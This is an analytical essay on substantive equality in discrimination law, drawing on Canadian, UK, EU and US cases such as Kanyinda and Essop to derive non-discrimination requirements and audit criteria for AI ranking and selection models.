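# Substantive Equality Law as a Source of Non-Discrimination Requirements for AI

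## Formal and substantive equality, and what it means to specify AI behaviour

Substantive equality is the view that equality depends on a rule's effects, given the disadvantages that groups already face. Lawyers contrast it with formal equality, the view that equality means applying the same rule to everyone. Courts in Canada, South Africa, India, the United Kingdom and the European Union accept, in different words and to different degrees, that identical treatment can discriminate and that different treatment is sometimes lawful or even compulsory. Organisations use artificial intelligence models to rank job applicants, flag fraud and check identities, and a model that applies one rule to everyone can still exclude a group. Instructing a model "do not discriminate" therefore leaves open which kind of equality it should deliver.

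*Law*, a chapter in Hilde Weerts's online teaching material on fair machine learning, gives the example of a police force that bars applicants shorter than 1.70 metres. Formal equality requires only that the rule treat a man and a woman of the same height identically, which it does. But the rule also excludes a large majority of women, and substantive equality requires a justification for that effect beyond the fact that the rule is the same for everyone.

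Formal equality, the rule that likes should be treated alike, is easy to state and fairly easy to check, and it helped to end the open exclusion of women and black people from jobs and schools. But *Substantive equality revisited* (Fredman, 2016) argues that the rule does not specify who is alike, and that treating everyone equally badly satisfies it. When a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its public swimming pools, the city closed them instead, a response lawyers call levelling down. The US Supreme Court held in 1971 that this treated everyone identically and so did not breach equality.

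### How a discrimination case runs

Every discrimination claim starts from a protected ground, meaning a characteristic such as sex, race or disability on which the law restricts differences in treatment or effect. EU employment law covers racial or ethnic origin, sex, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation, while EU law on goods and services covers only racial or ethnic origin and sex. Canada and South Africa leave their constitutional lists of grounds open, so courts can add to them. A closed list leaves much unfair treatment uncovered. For example, *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2022) describes Dutch insurers that charged drivers more if their apartment number contained a letter, as in 4A, which is not a protected ground.

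Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected ground. To prove it, a claimant normally points to a comparator, someone in a similar position but outside the group who was treated better. EU law accepts a hypothetical comparator if there is no real one. Comparison was difficult in pregnancy cases because there was no male equivalent, and for a while courts compared pregnant employees with men who were ill. Fredman dates real progress from when courts stopped requiring a male comparator.

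Indirect discrimination means a neutral rule or practice that disadvantages a protected group and lacks justification. Canadian courts call it "adverse impact discrimination". The height rule is a textbook example, even if the police chief never thought about women. Whether discrimination counts as direct or indirect matters a great deal in EU law, because an employer can justify indirect discrimination on fairly broad grounds, but direct discrimination only under a few exceptions set out in legislation.

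The burden of proof shifts during a case. First the claimant has to produce enough evidence to raise a presumption of discrimination. That evidence can be statistical, though *Law* stresses that EU courts rely on statistics far less than American courts do. The defendant then has to rebut the presumption or justify the rule. The first step is hard for an applicant rejected by a ranking model, because they see only their own rejection and not how the model scored anyone else.

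Justification is the defence that a disadvantageous rule serves a legitimate aim by suitable, necessary and proportionate means. The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, considered a real version of the height rule in *Kalliri* (2017), a case about the Greek police. The court accepted that fitness for police work is a legitimate aim. It doubted that height measures fitness, since some police jobs call for little physical force, and it pointed out that a test of physical ability would serve the aim with less disadvantage to women. Justifications often fail because a better-aimed alternative of this kind exists.

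The law also has names for treating people differently on purpose. A remedial measure is different treatment that an organisation adopts to reduce a group's disadvantage, such as reserving training places for women in a male-dominated trade. EU law calls this "positive action", and the limits on it vary sharply between countries. An accommodation changes a rule or system so that people it would otherwise exclude can comply with it or use it. Fredman's example is a Sikh construction worker who cannot wear a hard hat over his turban. Exempting him removes the barrier and keeps the safety rule for everyone else.

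### Fredman's four aims and MacKinnon's objection

Fredman doubts that any single principle can replace "treat likes alike". Under equality of results, women's representation can improve while little else does. Women may reach senior posts by adopting male working patterns and handing childcare to other women who remain badly paid. Under equality of opportunity, an employer can offer everyone the same opportunity and still disadvantage mothers by favouring an unbroken work history. Dignity, which Canadian and South African courts favoured, caused problems in practice. In *Gosselin* (2002), a Canadian claimant under thirty who received much lower welfare benefits than older people lost because the majority saw no sign that the scheme valued young people less. Six years later, the same court conceded that its dignity test had become an extra burden on claimants.

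Fredman proposes four aims and does not rank them. The first is to redress disadvantage, which includes both low pay and constraints on people's choices. This aim is deliberately asymmetric. It concerns women rather than men and disabled people rather than able-bodied people, so it cannot be met by closing swimming pools to everyone. The second is to counter stigma, stereotyping, humiliation and violence, which can hurt a well-off member of a group as much as a poor one. The third is voice, meaning both political representation and the ability to take part in community life on equal terms. The fourth is to accommodate difference and change structures, removing the detriment attached to a difference rather than the difference itself. Employers often object that adapting buildings or working hours costs too much. Fredman replies that, without intervention, mothers and disabled people already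 bear the cost.

The aims can conflict. A welfare benefit, for example, may relieve poverty but humiliate the people who claim it. Fredman wants a design that serves both aims rather than a rule about which takes priority, and this leaves much to judgment. Her framework is therefore more useful for identifying what a designer should consider than for resolving conflicts between the aims.

The aims of substantive equality do not translate equally well into requirements on a model. An auditor can measure disadvantage in a hiring model's output by counting who gets interviews. Stereotyping may show up in the wording of a model's answers even when groups get interviews at equal rates. Voice concerns whether the people affected had a say in the design, which output testing cannot reveal. Structural change usually means changing the job criteria, which is up to the employer.

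The journal that published Fredman's article also published a reply by Catharine MacKinnon and a rejoinder by Fredman, both listed in I·CONnect's *I·CON's current issue table of contents*. MacKinnon, an American legal scholar who had proposed substantive equality as a legal theory in a 1989 talk in Ottawa, objects that the four aims obscure hierarchy, which she considers the core of the matter. MacKinnon (2020), *Equality*, sets out the underlying reasoning. She observes that men differ from women as much as women differ from men, yet only women are disadvantaged by the difference. She concludes that inequality is a relation of dominance and subordination, which talk of "difference" makes look neutral, and that the hierarchy itself produces much of the difference. On this view, an aim such as "accommodate difference" starts from a description that the dominant group imposed.

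Fredman's article already suggests an answer. Her account of disadvantage includes domination, meaning structures that exclude people from decisions about their own actions, and she cites MacKinnon on the point. But she resists reducing equality to one principle, because each single principle that courts have tried has missed real wrongs. For someone writing requirements, the two positions differ less than they seem to. Both scholars reject a symmetrical test that gives disadvantage to men the same weight as disadvantage to women. MacKinnon's question of who ranks above whom is a good way to decide whether a disparity is a concern, and Fredman's list is more useful for working out what to repair.

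### Where a requirement can sit

A legal principle constrains a model only once somebody turns it into a behavioural requirement or an audit criterion. A behavioural requirement is a written rule for what the model must do or avoid in specified circumstances. An audit criterion is a measurement or record that lets an outsider judge whether the model meets such a requirement.

The developer, the company that trains the model, is the first to have the chance to specify its behaviour. It can write rules of conduct and train the model to follow them. One rule might be that the model never guesses an applicant's ethnicity from a name. Another might be that it warns an employer when a job criterion is likely to exclude a protected group. These rules apply wherever the model is used, so they have to be general. The developer does not know, for example, whether a particular warehouse job really involves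 lifting 25 kilograms.

The deployer, the organisation that puts the model to use, picks the criteria, writes the instructions, sets the cut-off and decides whether a person reviews the result. Much of the legal assessment depends on these choices, even though they look like technical settings. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, imagines a company that trains a system to find good employees and defines "good" as rarely late. If people with an immigrant background are poorer on average and live further from work, traffic jams and late trains will count against them, even where they outperform colleagues in everything else. He also notes that deployers often buy systems in which others have already made the important choices, and that some effects of those choices appear only in use.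 A deployer may therefore have to justify a definition of "good" that someone else chose.

Audits assess AI systems from outside. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) notes that New York City's Local Law 144 requires annual bias audits of automated tools for employment decisions. Annual audits may be too infrequent. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) tested language models from five providers in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, using 248,400 queries. Providers change, replace and retire their models on their own terms, and the paper concludes that an audit result is a "dated claim" about something the provider controls. In a discrimination case, unless the record gives the date and the model version, last year's clean audit may describe a different model from the one used to reject the claimant.

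### The swap test and three group statistics

The simplest audit is a swap test, which changes only a sign of group membership, such as a name, and checks whether the model's output changes. It is based on field experiments in which researchers answer job advertisements with matched CVs under different names. It works well for detecting direct discrimination. In the 1980s an employee of St George's Hospital Medical School in London wrote a program to copy the decisions of the school's human selectors. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius recount that the program gave negative weightings to women and to applicants classed as non-Caucasian. A swap test would detect this bias because changing the sex on an application would change its score.

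The height rule passes the swap test because it rejects Maria at 1.62 metres and would also reject Mario at the same height. A swap test misses indirect discrimination whenever the feature that causes the disadvantage stays fixed during the swap. Amazon's experimental CV-screening system, which the company says it never used, marked down phrases that pointed to women, such as membership of a women's chess team. A tester who changed only the first name would miss this, while one who also changed the chess team would catch it, so the result depends on what the tester counts as a sign of group membership. The test can also fail a system that is behaving lawfully. A system that gives a disabled applicant extra time changes its treatment based on disability, but the law may require it to do so.

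Group statistics compare a model's overall results across groups. A model has equal selection rates, which computer scientists call "demographic parity", if it selects the same share of each group. It has equal error rates if it wrongly rejects the same share of suitable people in each group and wrongly selects the same share of unsuitable people. Its scores are calibrated if, among the people who receive a given score, the same share of each group turn out to be suitable.

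All of these sound reasonable, but a model generally cannot satisfy them all at once. Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for jobs, and 50 from group A and 35 from group B would do the work well, so the base rates are 50% and 35%. The model selects 50 people from group A, 40 of whom are suitable. The table compares those figures with three ways of handling group B, each of which matches group A on one statistic. In this example, the only two scores are "selected" and "rejected".

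| | Group A | Group B, calibrated | Group B, equal error rates | Group B, equal selection rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number selected | 50 | 25 | 41 | 50 |
| Suitable people among the selected | 40 (80%) | 20 (80%) | 28 (68%) | 30 (60%) |
| Suitable people among the rejected | 10 (20%) | 15 (20%) | 7 (12%) | 5 (10%) |
| Share of suitable people wrongly rejected | 20% | 43% | 20% | 14% |
| Share of unsuitable people wrongly selected | 20% | 8% | 20% | 31% |

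The model cannot satisfy equal selection rates, equal error rates and calibration at once. To match group A's error rates, it must select 80% of group B's 35 suitable people (28) and 20% of its 65 unsuitable people (13), for a total of 41 rather than the 50 that equal selection rates require. For calibration, 80% of the people selected and 20% of those rejected must be suitable. With 35 suitable people in the group, this is possible only if the model selects 25 people, which leaves out 15 of the suitable ones. If the base rates were equal, one policy could satisfy all three criteria. A model that made no errors would reconcile calibration with equal error rates, but it would still select 50 people from one group and 35 from the other.

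According to *Law*, EU non-discrimination legislation contains no fairness metric or threshold, and compliance depends much more on the reasons for a design choice than on any metric. Selection rates correspond most closely to the first step of an indirect discrimination case, where the claimant shows a disadvantage, but they leave out the justification that follows. *Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws* (2023) examines equal selection rates alongside conditional demographic disparity, a proposed statistical version of the European test.

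Substantive equality also raises the question of where the 50 and the 35 in the table came from. If "suitable" means "rarely late", part of the gap between the groups reflects differences in bus services. *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2021) looks to egalitarian theory for a way out of the conflict, arguing that researchers on algorithmic fairness face the same trouble with narrow definitions that theorists of equality faced earlier. This does not make the numbers compatible, but an employer that changes a bad definition of suitability, or trains people who lacked the chance to qualify, may shrink the difference in base rates that caused the conflict.

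A gap between groups can also close because one group is treated worse. The calibrated policy wrongly rejects 43% of suitable people in group B and 20% in group A. If the model also rejected 43% of suitable people in group A, the gap would vanish without helping anyone in group B. This is levelling down, as in the Jackson swimming pools case. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) criticises it and draws on Fredman to argue that a focus on relative disadvantage can ignore stigma and humiliation. An audit criterion that records only the gap between groups will not detect levelling down, so the record should also include each group's own figures.

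### The American contrast

Many fairness tools were developed around United States law, which is structured differently. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court held that federal employment law forbids tests that act as "built-in headwinds" for minority groups and do not measure ability to do the job, whatever the employer intended. This is known as disparate impact. A claim under the constitution's equal protection clause, by contrast, requires proof of intent. Practice under the employment statute came to rely on numerical comparisons. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) cites the federal four-fifths rule, which treats a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's as a warning sign; in the table, the equal-error policy just passes at 82% and the calibrated one fails at 50%. A claimant can also point to a less discriminatory alternative.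 *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* explains that for AI this may mean training another model that performs as well and discriminates less. United States law allows far fewer remedial measures than the law of Canada or South Africa. Congress banned race- and sex-based adjustment of employment test scores in 1991, and in *Students for Fair Admissions* (2023) the Supreme Court struck down race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. Federal policy has since turned against disparate impact as well. Executive Order 14281, of April 2025, told agencies to give its enforcement low priority, and in December 2025 the Justice Department repealed its own disparate impact rules for bodies that receive federal money. Workers can still bring disparate impact claims themselves, because Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991 and an executive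 order cannot repeal a statute.

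## Canada: the exclusion of refugee claimants from subsidised daycare

A constitutional equality claim in Canada, unlike one in the United States, does not require proof of intent to discriminate. In *Quebec (Attorney General) v. Kanyinda* (2026), the Supreme Court of Canada found that a daycare rule discriminated on the basis of sex even though it did not mention sex and excluded both men and women.

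Bijou Cibuabua Kanyinda arrived in Quebec from the Democratic Republic of the Congo in October 2018 with three young children and immediately claimed refugee protection. She got a work permit and contacted three daycare centres, but could not get a subsidised place because she was a refugee claimant, someone still waiting for a decision on refugee status. She did not receive that decision until January 2021.

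Quebec has subsidised daycare since 1997, partly to help mothers work. In 2020 a subsidised place cost parents $8.35 a day, against an average of $38 for an unsubsidised one. The regulation lists eight categories of parents who qualify, including citizens, permanent residents, temporary foreign workers, some foreign students and people whose refugee claims have succeeded. Refugee claimants are not on the list. Without changing the regulation's text, officials interpreted the temporary worker category broadly from 2015 to 2018 to include claimants with work permits, then wrote to daycare centres to say they had stopped.

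### A distinction, then a disadvantage

Section 15(1) of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms guarantees everyone the equal protection and equal benefit of the law without discrimination. It names race, national or ethnic origin, colour, religion, sex, age and disability, and courts can add similar characteristics, which they call analogous grounds. A claimant has to prove two things:

1. The law creates a distinction based on a protected ground, either on its face or in its impact.
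2. The law imposes a burden or denies a benefit in a way that reinforces, perpetuates or exacerbates disadvantage.

The same two steps cover direct and indirect discrimination, so much less depends on the label than in EU law.

Judges intend step one to screen out few claims. A claimant must show that the rule at least contributes to a disproportionate impact on her group. She need not prove discriminatory intent, explain why the rule affects the group more, or show that the rule is the main cause. She also need not name a comparator group or show that every member of her group suffers.

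*Weatherall* (1993) shows what step two adds. Female guards could frisk male prisoners, but male guards could not frisk female prisoners. A swap test would flag this rule because it distinguishes by sex, but the court found no discrimination. It reasoned that women's violence against men is not comparable to men's violence against women, and that a search by a guard of the opposite sex often affects women more severely.

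### From Andrews to Sharma

The test goes back to *Andrews v. Law Society of British Columbia* (1989), one of the court's earliest section 15 judgments. Judges had read equality formalistically under the older Canadian Bill of Rights. In *Andrews*, the court accepted that identical treatment can itself produce inequality. It defined discrimination by its effect, as a distinction, intended or not, that puts burdens on a group that others do not carry or withholds opportunities that others have. It also treated whether a law discriminates and whether the government can justify it as separate questions. The court later departed from this approach by adopting a dignity test, which it dropped in *Kapp* (2008).

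*Fraser v. Canada* (2020) concerned three female officers of the Royal Canadian Mounted Police who struggled to combine full-time work with childcare. According to the Supreme Court of Canada's *Case in Brief* (2020), the force began to let officers share a job in December 1997. Full-time officers who took unpaid leave or were suspended could later buy back the missing pension credit, but job-sharers could not. The lower courts attributed the women's loss to their own choices, but the Supreme Court found sex discrimination. The statistical evidence was unusually clear. From 2010 to 2014, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Superannuation policy created a distinction based on protected ground of sex*, every officer working reduced hours through job-sharing was a woman, and most gave childcare as the reason. The legal scholar Watson Hamilton counts it as only the third claim of its kind to succeed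 under section 15 since 1985, and the first in 22 years.

In *R. v. Sharma* (2022), by contrast, the Supreme Court of Canada rejected the equality claim by five votes to four. Cheyenne Sharma, a young Indigenous woman, had pleaded guilty to importing two kilograms of cocaine. CFJC Today's *Court says conditional sentence curbs are constitutional in Indigenous case* (2022) reports that she did it for $20,000, to avoid being evicted with her daughter. The Criminal Code barred her from serving her sentence in the community. She argued that this affected Indigenous offenders most, because judges must otherwise pay particular attention to their circumstances when considering alternatives to prison.

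The majority of the Supreme Court of Canada (2022) accepted that the imprisonment of Indigenous people is a crisis, but held that Sharma had not shown that these provisions contributed to it. The Asper Centre, a constitutional rights centre, notes that historic disadvantage alone was not enough for the majority. The four dissenters would have inferred the effect from how the provisions cut off the special sentencing rules. Some lawyers read *Sharma* as making step one harder to meet. The majority in *Kanyinda* denied this, saying that the judges in *Sharma* had applied the same test but disagreed about the evidence.

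### How Kanyinda proved her case

Kanyinda had better evidence of results than Sharma, but it was less clear than the figures in *Fraser*. The trial judge dismissed her claim because no one could tell how the extra daycare costs would be divided between male and female claimants. The Supreme Court of Canada held that she did not need to prove this.

Two kinds of evidence can support step one. The first concerns the physical, social or cultural barriers that members of the group face. A claimant can testify about these, call an expert, or ask the judge to take judicial notice, which means accepting a well-established fact without proof. The second concerns the rule's effects in practice and can consist of statistics, case studies, interviews or expert testimony. Ideally a claimant brings both, but neither is compulsory. Governments usually hold more data than the people who sue them, and the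 University of Toronto Faculty of Law Review's *Fraser v Canada* adds that problems affecting some populations may be under-documented. Judges will infer an effect without statistics where it is "apparent and immediate". They will also draw a reasonable inference from several pieces of evidence that would each be insufficient alone.

Most of Kanyinda's evidence came from a report by Jill Hanley, a professor of social work at McGill University. Hanley described the group's situation using research showing that mothers are more likely than fathers to stay at home when daycare is unaffordable, and that women head most single-parent households. Only a fifth of the refugee claimants she surveyed had family in the Montreal region, so few could ask relatives to help with childcare. Her evidence of the exclusion's effects came from interviews with mothers and a survey of 325 claimants. A quarter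 of the unemployed respondents with children under six said childcare was too expensive for them to work, and all who said so were women. Six judges, led by Justice Karakatsanis, concluded that the exclusion created a distinction based on sex, even though it also harmed some men.

At step two, the majority considered how staying at home affects these women. Their skills and savings shrink, gaps open in their careers, and many put off training. They have fewer chances to learn French, and some become isolated and depressed. Poverty and insecure immigration status make all of this worse. Quebec's scheme was meant to benefit women, and section 15(2) protects programmes for disadvantaged groups, but the majority held that people excluded from such programmes can still challenge them.

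### Why the justification failed

Section 1 of the Charter allows reasonable limits on rights, and the government has to prove that a limit is reasonable. Under the *Oakes* test (1986), it must show that the limit serves a pressing and substantial objective, is rationally connected to that objective, impairs the right as little as possible, and has benefits that outweigh its harm.

Quebec said it wanted to reserve subsidies for people with a sufficient link to the province, and pointed out that almost half of refugee claims between 2017 and 2020 had failed. The majority assumed that this objective was important enough but found no rational connection between it and the exclusion. Those eligible already included temporary workers and foreign students, whose ties to Quebec may be weaker. Refugee claimants can apply for work permits and send their children to school, and Canada has promised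 not to expel them before it decides their claims.

Justice Rowe agreed that the rule discriminated but thought this reasoning went too far. He noted that Quebec selects its temporary workers and students through its own programmes but does not select refugee claimants, so distinguishing between them is at least logical. He seems right on this point, since the majority itself described rational connection as an undemanding standard. He found that the rule failed at the final balancing. Quebec warned that including claimants might threaten the sustainability of its services but offered no evidence, while the harm to the women was severe and well documented.

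The court read refugee claimants into the list and removed the Court of Appeal's condition that they hold a work permit. Chief Justice Wagner supported this with an older judicial preference for "equal vineyards" over "equal graveyards", that is, for extending a benefit to those excluded rather than taking it away from everyone, as Jackson did with its swimming pools. The remedy may not last, because Canadian legislatures can override section 15 through the Charter's "notwithstanding clause". *Supreme Court of Canada Rules that Excluding Refugee Claimants from Subsidized Childcare* (St-Hilaire, 2026) describes politicians turning to that option immediately.

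### Where the judges disagreed

Eight of the nine judges found an unjustified violation but disagreed about the kind of discrimination. The majority held that a woman's "intersecting identities and realities" matter at both steps. The rule excluded a group in which women carried most of the childcare, rather than women in general, so the judges could see its effect on women only by looking within that group.

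Rowe objected to considering circumstances such as poverty or immigration status at step one. If they help to establish the distinction, he argued, courts will end up protecting "hybridized" grounds that nobody has formally recognised. He would consider them at step two and again in the final balancing under section 1. Karakatsanis replied that the distinction must always be tied to a protected ground, here sex. *A Bright Future for Canadian Equality Law?* (Campbell, 2026) welcomes the majority's approach because it takes account of circumstances that are not themselves protected grounds. The dispute made no difference in this case, since Rowe also found a distinction based on sex, from much the same evidence. He wanted courts to take causation seriously, but he found that Hanley's report as a whole proved the link. The report summarised the research literature and quoted several mothers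 who could not work because they could not afford daycare, while no man in the interviews gave that reason.

Chief Justice Wagner thought the case could be decided without comparing men and women, because the regulation directly excludes refugee claimants by leaving them off a closed list. He would have recognised refugee claimant status as an analogous ground, citing historical disadvantage, political powerlessness, stereotypes about queue-jumping and the fact that claimants cannot change their status by themselves. Justices Rowe and Côté rejected the new ground because the status is temporary, and the majority left the question open. Wagner's analysis fits the wording of the rule better, but it would extend constitutional protection to a status that immigration law and many social programmes use to distinguish between people.

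Côté, the only dissenter, argued that the rule distinguished some women from other women, because citizens and permanent residents got the subsidy whatever their sex and refugee claimants did not. She had reasoned similarly in *Fraser*, where she thought the pension rules drew a distinction based on caregiving rather than sex. She also warned of a circular argument. If a government helped only some women, those left out would remain worse off than men in their position, so every partial programme would count as discriminatory and governments would have a reason not to start one.

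Because women do more childcare, almost any limit on a daycare subsidy, including an income cap, could disadvantage the women it excludes more than the men. Under the majority's approach, courts separate acceptable limits from unacceptable ones at step two and under section 1. An income cap might well survive, but the government would have to defend it.

Côté then examined the survey. Of the 325 respondents, 174 had children with them in Quebec, about 100 of those had a child under six, and about 62 of the 100 were out of work. The "100% women" figure describes a quarter of those 62, or 15 or 16 people. The report also didn't give the sex of respondents in each category, which may matter more than the small number. If half of the 62 were women, a random draw of 15 would be all female less than once in 300,000 tries. If 56 were women, it would happen about once in six. Without knowing how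 many were women, nobody can say how striking the result is. The majority could accept this weakness because the interviews, the research literature and earlier judgments all supported the same conclusion.

Côté also doubted that the rule made anyone worse off. After a tax credit, a single parent with one child and an income of $27,500 paid $9.66 a day for an unsubsidised place, only $1.31 more than for a subsidised one. Wagner answered that claimants could not get the credit in advance, so they still had to pay the full fee each day. The underlying disagreement was about the baseline. Côté compared the women with how they would have fared if Quebec had helped no one, whereas the majority compared them with the parents who got the subsidy.

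### What an auditor could take from the test

The Charter binds governments, so the two steps apply most directly to a public agency that uses a model to allocate benefits. Private employers are bound by human rights statutes, which a neutral standard can also violate through its effects, as an aerobic test for forest firefighters did in *Meiorin* (1999). The reasoning in *Kanyinda* is useful to an auditor in either setting.

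Suppose 800 people apply for jobs, and a ranking model marks down gaps in employment. Eighty of the applicants are refugee claimants.

| | Women selected | Men selected |
|---|---|---|
| Refugee claimants | 2 of 40 (5%) | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| Everyone else | 120 of 360 (33%) | 110 of 360 (31%) |
| All applicants | 122 of 400 (30.5%) | 122 of 400 (30.5%) |

An audit by sex finds no difference between women and men. An audit that crosses sex with race, age and disability could also miss the problem, because refugee claimant status is not a protected ground in Canada. An auditor who follows the majority compares women with men within any group that a criterion severely affects, whether or not the law protects that group. The comparison is still based on a protected ground, sex, as Karakatsanis required.

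No auditor can check every combination of characteristics. Two sexes, five ethnic groups, three age bands and disability status already make 60 subgroups, so 1,200 applicants would leave an average of 20 in each, and some large gaps would appear by chance. The court's two kinds of evidence suggest starting with research and testimony about which people, such as mothers with no relatives nearby, face barriers that are likely to matter under the model's criteria, and then measuring the results for those people.

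Subgroup counts will often still be small. If the model selects 2 of 12 people in a subgroup, the rate is 17%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 48%, and one more selection would raise the rate to 25%. An auditor who reports "no significant difference" on such figures has learned very little, and should publish the counts as well as the percentages. Under the majority's reasoning, limited statistics are a reason to look for interviews and other evidence, and an audit standard could require auditors to do the same instead of recording a pass.

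Unlike Hanley, an auditor of a model can also submit thousands of test applications with the relevant career gap and see how the model scores them. That deals with the problem of a small sample, as long as the invented applications resemble real ones.

Quebec's failed justification suggests another check. The deployer records the purpose of each criterion, and the auditor looks for people the model accepts who serve that purpose no better than those it rejects. An employer that marks applicants down for career gaps because it wants staff who will stay, yet readily hires students on one-year visas, has much the same problem as Quebec. The employer might answer that the model treats women no worse than the recruiters it replaced. That answer uses a baseline close to Côté's, and the majority's reasoning gives it little support.

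Step two is much harder to measure. An auditor can calculate the gap between 5% and 30% from a log of applications, scores and decisions, but the log won't show that the rejected women have no one to mind their children, or that they lose skills, savings and French during another year at home. *Weatherall* illustrates that a clear difference in treatment may not be discriminatory once a court considers the history behind it. The deployer therefore has to produce a separate document that names the group, sets out the evidence of its disadvantage and explains how the model's decisions add to it. An auditor can check that the document exists and that its sources are real and recent. But judges can disagree about whether such an account of disadvantage is right, and Côté reached the opposite conclusion from her eight colleagues on the same record.

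## United Kingdom: a promotion test with an unexplained racial gap

In *Kanyinda*, there was a known reason why losing subsidised daycare affected mothers more than fathers, but sometimes nobody knows why a rule affects one group more than another. In *Essop and others v Home Office (UK Border Agency)* (2017), the UK Supreme Court held unanimously that workers can still claim indirect discrimination in such cases.

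The Home Office, the ministry responsible for immigration and policing, required staff who wanted promotion to certain grades to pass a Core Skills Assessment. The test was the same for every post, and those who passed then took a second one for the particular job. In 2010 a firm of occupational psychologists reported to the Home Office that black and minority ethnic candidates passed at 40.3% of the rate of white candidates, and candidates aged 35 or over passed at 37.4% of the rate of younger candidates. Gaps that large would arise by chance about one time in a thousand. Forty-nine staff brought claims, led by Mr Essop, an immigration officer since 1995.

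These percentages are ratios of pass rates. If 60% of white candidates passed, about 24% of minority candidates did, and if 90% passed, about 36% did. Both ratios are roughly half the American four-fifths threshold, although the British statute has no numerical threshold. The psychologists had a more detailed ethnic breakdown but pooled all non-white candidates, because a larger group gives more reliable figures. Pooling avoids the tiny subgroups that troubled Justice Côté in *Kanyinda*, but it can hide differences between minorities, such as when one did as well as white candidates and another did far worse.

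### Which causes a claimant must prove

The Equality Act 2010, which largely follows EU law here, defines indirect discrimination in four parts:

1. The employer applies, or would apply, the same "provision, criterion or practice" to people outside the claimant's group.
2. It puts the claimant's group at a particular disadvantage compared with other people.
3. It puts the claimant at that disadvantage.
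4. The employer cannot show that it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim.

The Home Office argued that the claimants had to establish why minority and older candidates failed more often. The Court of Appeal agreed, and said each claimant also had to show that they had failed for that same reason. Lady Hale, writing for the Supreme Court, found that neither the Act nor any earlier version of the definition since 1975 required claimants to explain such a disparity. The reason is often obvious, as with height rules, but she gave chess as an example where it is not. Women have on average achieved lower chess grades than men, for reasons nobody agrees on, and requiring a high chess grade for a job would still put women at a disadvantage.

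Claimants in indirect discrimination cases still have to prove that the rule caused the disadvantage, both for the group and for themselves. In direct discrimination, the causal link is instead between the protected ground and the treatment. Lady Hale noted that a correlation is not the same as a causal link. In *Essop*, she defined the disadvantage as failing the test, which minority and older candidates did disproportionately often. A claimant who sat the test and failed had therefore suffered the same disadvantage as the group, and did not have to show that ethnicity or age contributed to the failure.

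The Home Office objected that undeserving claimants would "coat tail" on the deserving ones. Suppose 24 of 100 minority candidates pass the test, compared with 60 of every 100 white candidates. Seventy-six minority candidates fail, but only 40 would have failed at the white rate. Nobody can identify which 36 people make up the difference.

Lady Hale answered that an employer can show that a particular candidate failed for reasons of his own, such as not preparing, turning up late or leaving the paper unfinished, in which case the test did not cause his disadvantage. The employer can also justify the test itself. Her approach is generous to some candidates who would have failed any test, but the Court of Appeal's rule could have left all 76 without a claim and would have given an employer good reason not to investigate its own test.

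Lady Hale saw "no shame" in having to justify a rule, and thought a wise employer would monitor its effects and look for ways to reduce any disparity. She said the ban on indirect discrimination aims for equality of results where no justification exists. The court did not decide whether the Home Office could justify the assessment and sent the claims back to the employment tribunal.

### A pay gap with an innocent cause

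The court decided *Essop* together with the case of Mr Naeem, an imam who worked as a prison chaplain. In his case the cause of the pay gap was known. Until 2002 the Prison Service hired Muslim chaplains only by the session, because it believed there were too few Muslim prisoners to justify salaried posts. Salaries rose with length of service, and when Naeem became a salaried employee in 2004, it took 17 years to reach the top of the pay scale. By April 2011 Christian chaplains earned £33,811 on average and Muslim chaplains £31,847. The pay scale would pass a swap test, since a Christian who had started on the same day with the same appraisals would have earned the same.

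The Court of Appeal rejected Naeem's claim because the pay gap reflected start dates, which it did not consider peculiar to Muslims. Lady Hale replied that doing most of the childcare is not peculiar to womanhood either, yet courts accept that it can put women at a disadvantage when employers reward length of service. The cause of a disadvantage need not be unlawful, or even within the employer's control, so the Prison Service had to justify its pay scale.

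An appeal tribunal had earlier found no discrimination because it left chaplains hired before 2002 out of the comparison. The Supreme Court held that the comparison should include everyone the rule affects. Auditors can easily make the same mistake with statistical controls. If a hiring model rewards years of experience, an auditor who compares only applicants with equal experience will miss any disparity caused by rewarding experience.

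Naeem still lost. The employment tribunal had found that a chaplain needs at most six years to become fully experienced, but it accepted that the Prison Service was moving to a shorter pay scale and that government limits on pay had interrupted the change. Lady Hale said that a tribunal must consider faster ways of removing a disadvantage if someone suggests them or they are obvious. The appeal tribunal had proposed several, such as backdating Naeem's service, but the Supreme Court could not reopen the factual question of whether they would have worked.

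### Models whose reasons nobody can read

Suppose an employer rejects applicants whose score from a neural network falls below a cut-off, and nobody can say how the network arrives at its scores. Under *Essop*, a rejected woman can treat the cut-off as the rule, show that women clear it less often than men, and show that she fell below it. She does not need access to the model's workings. The employer then has to justify the cut-off, and not knowing why women clear it less often is no defence.

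An employer can justify a model it cannot explain, but it needs other evidence. It could check whether scores predict job performance, although it will have performance records only for the people it hired. It could also test whether a different cut-off, set of inputs or model would work as well with a smaller gap. Answering an individual claim is harder. The Home Office could produce an unfinished exam paper, and an employer hiring drivers could point to a missing licence, but an employer cannot rely on a low score when the applicant is challenging that score.

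An employer that cannot tell what its model relies on also cannot be sure that the justification defence is available. If a criterion corresponds exactly to a protected ground, as state pension age did when it differed for men and women, British courts treat it as direct discrimination. *Algorithmic discrimination* (Kelly-Lyth, 2025), a barrister's lecture, notes that employers can rarely justify direct discrimination, even when it is unintended. The employer cannot simply add points to minority candidates' scores either, because the Act's tie-break rule, at issue in *Furlong* (2019), allows a preference only between equally qualified candidates.

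The Home Office staff had the psychologists' report, but *Essop* is of little use to an applicant who cannot get the figures. An audit standard could supply equivalent figures by requiring the deployer to record how many people in each group pass each stage, including the cut-off. Some employers already collect the necessary data. The ICO, the data protection regulator, found in *Fairness, bias and discrimination* that most of the recruitment tools it looked at ask an optional demographic question at the end, and that employers use the answers to monitor for bias and not to choose candidates. Because the question is optional, the record should also show how many people skipped it.

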